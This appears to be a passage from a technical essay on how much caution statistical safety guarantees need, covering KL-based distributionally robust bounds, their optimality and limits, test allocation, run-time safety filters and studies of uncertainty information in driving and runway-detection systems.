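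How much of this is excess depends on the miss rate in use. If that rate doubles, the true figure is 0.36, and the certified figure is about 7 times the true one instead of 26 times.

Engineers can also express an ambiguity set as a stricter threshold, which makes it easier to see how much the radius tightens the requirement. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a limit on failure probability over a Kullback–Leibler set is equivalent to an ordinary limit with a lower permitted probability. If the set is defined by kl(b, p) ≤ r, a radius of 0.01 lowers the detector's limit from 0.01 to about 0.0016.

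### The least cautious valid limit

Sampling error makes some caution unavoidable, and Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) work out how much in *From Data to Decisions*. They study predictors, rules that turn test results into a predicted average loss. If a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0, the predicted loss is an upper bound on the miss rate.

Disappointment occurs when the true cost is higher than predicted. With the raw average as the predictor, this happens about half the time, even with a very large sample. Van Parys and colleagues therefore require that, for every true distribution, the probability of disappointment shrink at least as fast as e^(−rn), ignoring slower-changing factors, where n is the sample size and r is a chosen rate. Among the predictors that meet this requirement, they look for the one with the lowest predictions.

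The answer is the worst-case cost over every distribution Q with

KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r

where P̂ is the observed distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all possible outcomes. This is the likelihood ambiguity set. No other predictor that meets the requirement gives a lower prediction for any test result. The search covered every continuous function of the observed shares, so the distributionally robust form is a result of the proof and not an assumption.

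An example shows how the proof works. With r = 0.003 and an observed miss rate of 0.003, the worst case is 0.0094. Suppose another predictor gives 0.008 for the same result, and the true miss rate is 0.0085. That predictor then disappoints whenever the observed rate is close to 0.003. By Sanov's theorem, which describes how quickly unlikely samples become rarer as n grows, the probability of this is roughly

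e^(−n·kl(0.003, 0.0085)) = e^(−0.0024n)

which shrinks more slowly than e^(−0.003n). The predictor therefore breaks the requirement. The same argument works against any predictor that goes below the worst case, even for a single test result.

This is compatible with the rejection rates, even though Clopper–Pearson is valid and gives 0.0077 for the same data, because the theorem ignores slowly changing factors that Clopper–Pearson calculates exactly. The theorem's predictors also can't depend on n. With 10,000 tests, the same miss rate and the same r, the permitted error δ would fall to about 1 in 10 trillion, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would be 0.0091, close to 0.0094.

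Most safety specifications keep δ fixed as n grows, so the theorem doesn't identify the best bound for them. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, find that the least conservative method depends on how fast the probability of disappointment has to fall. If it has to fall faster than exponentially, the best method is classical robust optimisation, which protects against the worst outcome without using probabilities. If it has to fall exponentially, the Kullback–Leibler set is best. For slower rates, the best method adds a variance penalty to the average. A fixed δ of 5% is closest to this last case.

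Van Parys and colleagues also give a guarantee for a finite number of tests. If there are d possible outcomes, the probability of disappointment is at most

(n+1)^d · e^(−rn)

This is too loose to be useful for the detector. With two outcomes and 1,000 tests, 95% confidence requires r = 0.017, which raises the limit from 0.0094 to 0.026. With 20 outcomes, the limit is 0.14.

Conservatism here means the difference between the predicted cost and the observed average, which is added to avoid disappointment. For small r, this difference is roughly √(2r) times the standard deviation of the observed costs, so doubling r increases it by only about 41%. With r fixed at 0.003, the difference is 0.0064 when the observed miss rate is 0.003 and 0.039 when the rate is one half.

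### What the optimality result doesn't cover

The proof assumes a finite list of possible outcomes, but light and distance vary continuously. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) examines this assumption for a team that compares many decisions on the same data and needs every prediction to hold. The Kullback–Leibler set is the smallest closed convex set that gives this guarantee when there are finitely many outcomes. The paper constructs a case with infinitely many outcomes where the guarantee fails, even though the cost changes continuously. It restores the guarantee by also letting the distribution move a small Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov distance, and shows that the resulting limit is nearly the least conservative possible.

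The assumption that matters most for safety is that the tests are independent samples from the distribution encountered in use. Because the optimal set relies on this assumption, it does not account for distribution shift, and neither does the Chernoff limit.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, distinguish sampling error from measurement noise and from records that are completely wrong. They call sampling error perhaps the mildest of the three because it shrinks with more data and the others don't. A predictor based on the Kullback–Leibler set alone can severely underestimate the true loss when the data are noisy.

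Suppose 2 in every 1,000 tests recorded as detections were really misses. A detector with a recorded miss rate of 0.003 then has a true rate of about 0.005. After 100,000 tests the Chernoff limit is 0.0034, well below the true rate, and more tests would move it closer to 0.003. Bennouna and Van Parys propose a set that combines the Kullback–Leibler and Lévy–Prokhorov distances to cover all three problems. Protecting against these wrong records would raise the detector's limit by roughly 0.002.

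### Recovering the slack

A tighter bound is the cheapest improvement, because it needs no new data or assumptions.

Teams can also put their tests where the result is most sensitive. Suppose a miss leads to a collision 1% of the time at long range, 10% at medium range and always at short range. The miss rates are about 0.10, 0.03 and 0.003. If c is the chance that a miss at a given range leads to a collision, the variance of the estimated collision rate is

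Σ c²p(1−p)/n

summed over the three ranges, each with its own c, p and n. The variance is smallest when n is proportional to c√(p(1−p)). With 3,000 tests in total, this means 120 at long range, 685 at medium range and 2,195 at short range. An equal split would need about 5,300 tests for the same precision. The team needs rough miss rates from a pilot test to choose the split, but a poor choice only makes the result less precise.

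Using fewer simultaneous intervals makes the bound less conservative, because it is very unlikely that every part was lucky in its tests at once. Suppose a system fails if any of ten parts fails, and each part failed in 3 of its 1,000 tests. The measured rates add up to 0.03. If each part gets a tenth of the permitted 5% error, its Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.011, and the ten limits add up to 0.11. Pooling the tests instead gives 30 failures in 10,000, which puts the limit at 0.0041 for the average rate and 0.041 for the sum. Pooling works here because every part had the same number of tests.

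Structural knowledge can reduce conservatism even more, as Meggendorfer and colleagues found when they removed probabilities that were irrelevant to the question. It can also relate the remaining probabilities to one another. In the road example, if the detector missed none of the 25 test obstacles in each of the 40 distance bins, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.23 for each bin on its own. If engineers also know that the miss rate never increases as an obstacle gets closer, the rate in the nearest bin can't exceed the rate in any other bin. All 1,000 tests then count as evidence for the nearest bin, and its limit falls to 0.0067. But a detector may have trouble with a close obstacle that no longer fits in the image. The assumption would then be false, and the true miss rate could exceed the limit.

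Information collected while the system is running can limit caution to the conditions that need it. Suppose tests have given upper limits on the miss rate of 0.018 in fog and 0.0056 elsewhere, and 30% of encounters are in fog. If the car's two looks are independent within each condition, it has up to 1.2 collisions in 10,000 encounters and fails the specification. Driving slowly enough in fog to get a third independent look would lower that limit to about 0.24. A car with a reliable fog sensor would have to drive slowly in only 30% of encounters, while one that can't recognise fog would have to do so in all of them.

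In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) use run-time information both to relax a guarantee and to tighten it. They note that a designer who sets wide bounds on the model's error shrinks the set of states that count as safe, which restricts what the robot can learn, while narrow bounds may not hold on the real robot.

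One method uses a Gaussian process to estimate the unknown disturbance in each state from flight data, and calculates a safe set from the resulting bounds. The method acts as a safety filter that lets the learning program act freely inside the set and intervenes at the edge, or when new measurements are inconsistent with the bounds.

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on a small four-rotor drone that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. The drone learned without crashing, and when they turned on a fan it had never encountered, it retreated from the disturbed area. Without the run-time check, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground. They acknowledge that the calculations scale poorly with the number of variables.

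### Does uncertainty information improve the system?

A component can also report how unsure it is about each output. This should let the rest of the system be cautious only when necessary, but the benefit depends on how the system uses the information. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of a driving system in simulations based on real roads. One version ignored uncertainty. The other four each paired one of two measures of uncertainty about another vehicle's path with one of two responses: keeping a larger distance from that vehicle or concentrating on staying in lane.

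They added errors to the recorded motion of the other vehicle and measured the share of possible errors for which the average cost stayed below a threshold. The overall cost included collision risk, progress and lane keeping. The safety cost depended only on the smallest distance to other road users.

| Version | Errors tolerated, overall cost | Errors tolerated, safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 9.2% | 3.6% |
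| Uncertainty within the likeliest path, more distance | 0% | 3.6% |
| Uncertainty within the likeliest path, lane keeping | 100% | 0% |
| Uncertainty between paths, more distance | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Uncertainty between paths, lane keeping | 100% | 0% |

Deglurkar and colleagues conclude that uncertainty information can make a system more robust, and at least one version supports this under each cost. But no version improved on the baseline under both costs. The lane-keeping versions tolerated every error under the overall cost and none under the safety cost, so lane-keeping was not the safer response, even though it sounds more cautious.

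Their second study shows how a better downstream component can relax the requirement on a detector. A Boeing system looks for vehicles on the runway as an aircraft lands, and a tracker combines the detector's confidence scores over time. Two trackers that used the mean and variance of recent scores tolerated badly calibrated scores better than the third, which used each score as given.

Suppose a system is allowed to produce a bad result in at most 5% of tracks. With well-calibrated scores, a simple tracker and a better one both produce a bad result in 2% of tracks. With badly calibrated scores, the simple tracker does so in 50% of tracks and the better one in 10%. The system can then stay within the 5% limit if scores are badly calibrated in no more than about 6% of tracks with the simple tracker, or 37% with the better one.

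In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) use a language model to translate written instructions for a simulated vehicle into formal requirements. They generate ten translations of each instruction and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. The program combines the most common translations into one requirement that satisfies all of them, then tries to build a controller that meets it. If it can't, it issues no controller.

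Using more translations makes the requirement stricter. The program uses 300 specifications with known correct translations to choose the smallest number of translations that keeps the risk below a stated limit. The risk is the chance that the program issues a controller whose requirement doesn't guarantee what the user intended.

| Method | Permitted risk | Measured risk | Controllers issued |
|---|---|---|---|
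| One translation | none stated | 22.7% | 88.5% |
| Combined translations | 25% | 22.9% | 89.5% |
| Combined translations | 20% | 16.4% | 86.3% |
| Combined translations | 15% | 13.5% | 84.6% |
| Combined translations | 10% | 0% | 0% |

At a permitted risk of 15%, uncertainty information clearly helped. The program issued 4 percentage points fewer controllers than with a single translation, and the share of issued controllers that counted as wrong fell from about 26% to 16%. At a permitted risk of 10%, the program refused every instruction.

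A better statistical bound would not have prevented this, because the correction for having only 300 specifications was about 0.3 percentage points. Even with all ten translations combined, the risk was too high. The true risk may be lower, since the test counts a controller as wrong whenever its requirement doesn't logically imply the intended one, even if the vehicle would have behaved correctly.

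### Is the remaining caution justified?

One view is that a valid guarantee requires excess caution. The optimality theorem is strong evidence for this, because any less cautious predictor must underestimate the risk too often under some distribution. The excess can also be modest, as it was for Bayat and Jungers at a permitted risk of 15%. Loose bounds can even compensate for other mistakes, as Hoeffding's bound did in the tools that Kueffner and colleagues studied.

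The opposing view is that too much caution pushes engineers towards weaker assumptions. This has happened in research. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommended cross-validation, and Peper and colleagues reported a median, but neither choice keeps the original theorem's guarantee.

A high rejection rate also encourages a team to retest a detector that failed. Retesting weakens the stated confidence in the same way as stopping a test when the results look good.

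The evidence that excessive caution leaves safeguards unused is weaker. A program that refuses every instruction is useless, but Bayat and Jungers ran a simulation and did not study how operators react. The other examples come from researchers adjusting their own methods.

Engineers can calculate how much caution is necessary to account for sampling error. Rejecting a good detector 18% of the time is reasonable for a guarantee based on 1,000 tests, but a 95% rejection rate is mostly due to a poor choice of bound. Engineers can't make the same calculation for distribution shift, and the allowance for it is the easiest number to change when a system fails. If the team assumes that the miss rate can rise by a factor of 1.25 instead of 2, the certified figure falls from 2.4 to 0.93 collisions in 10,000, and the car passes without any change to the detector or the data.
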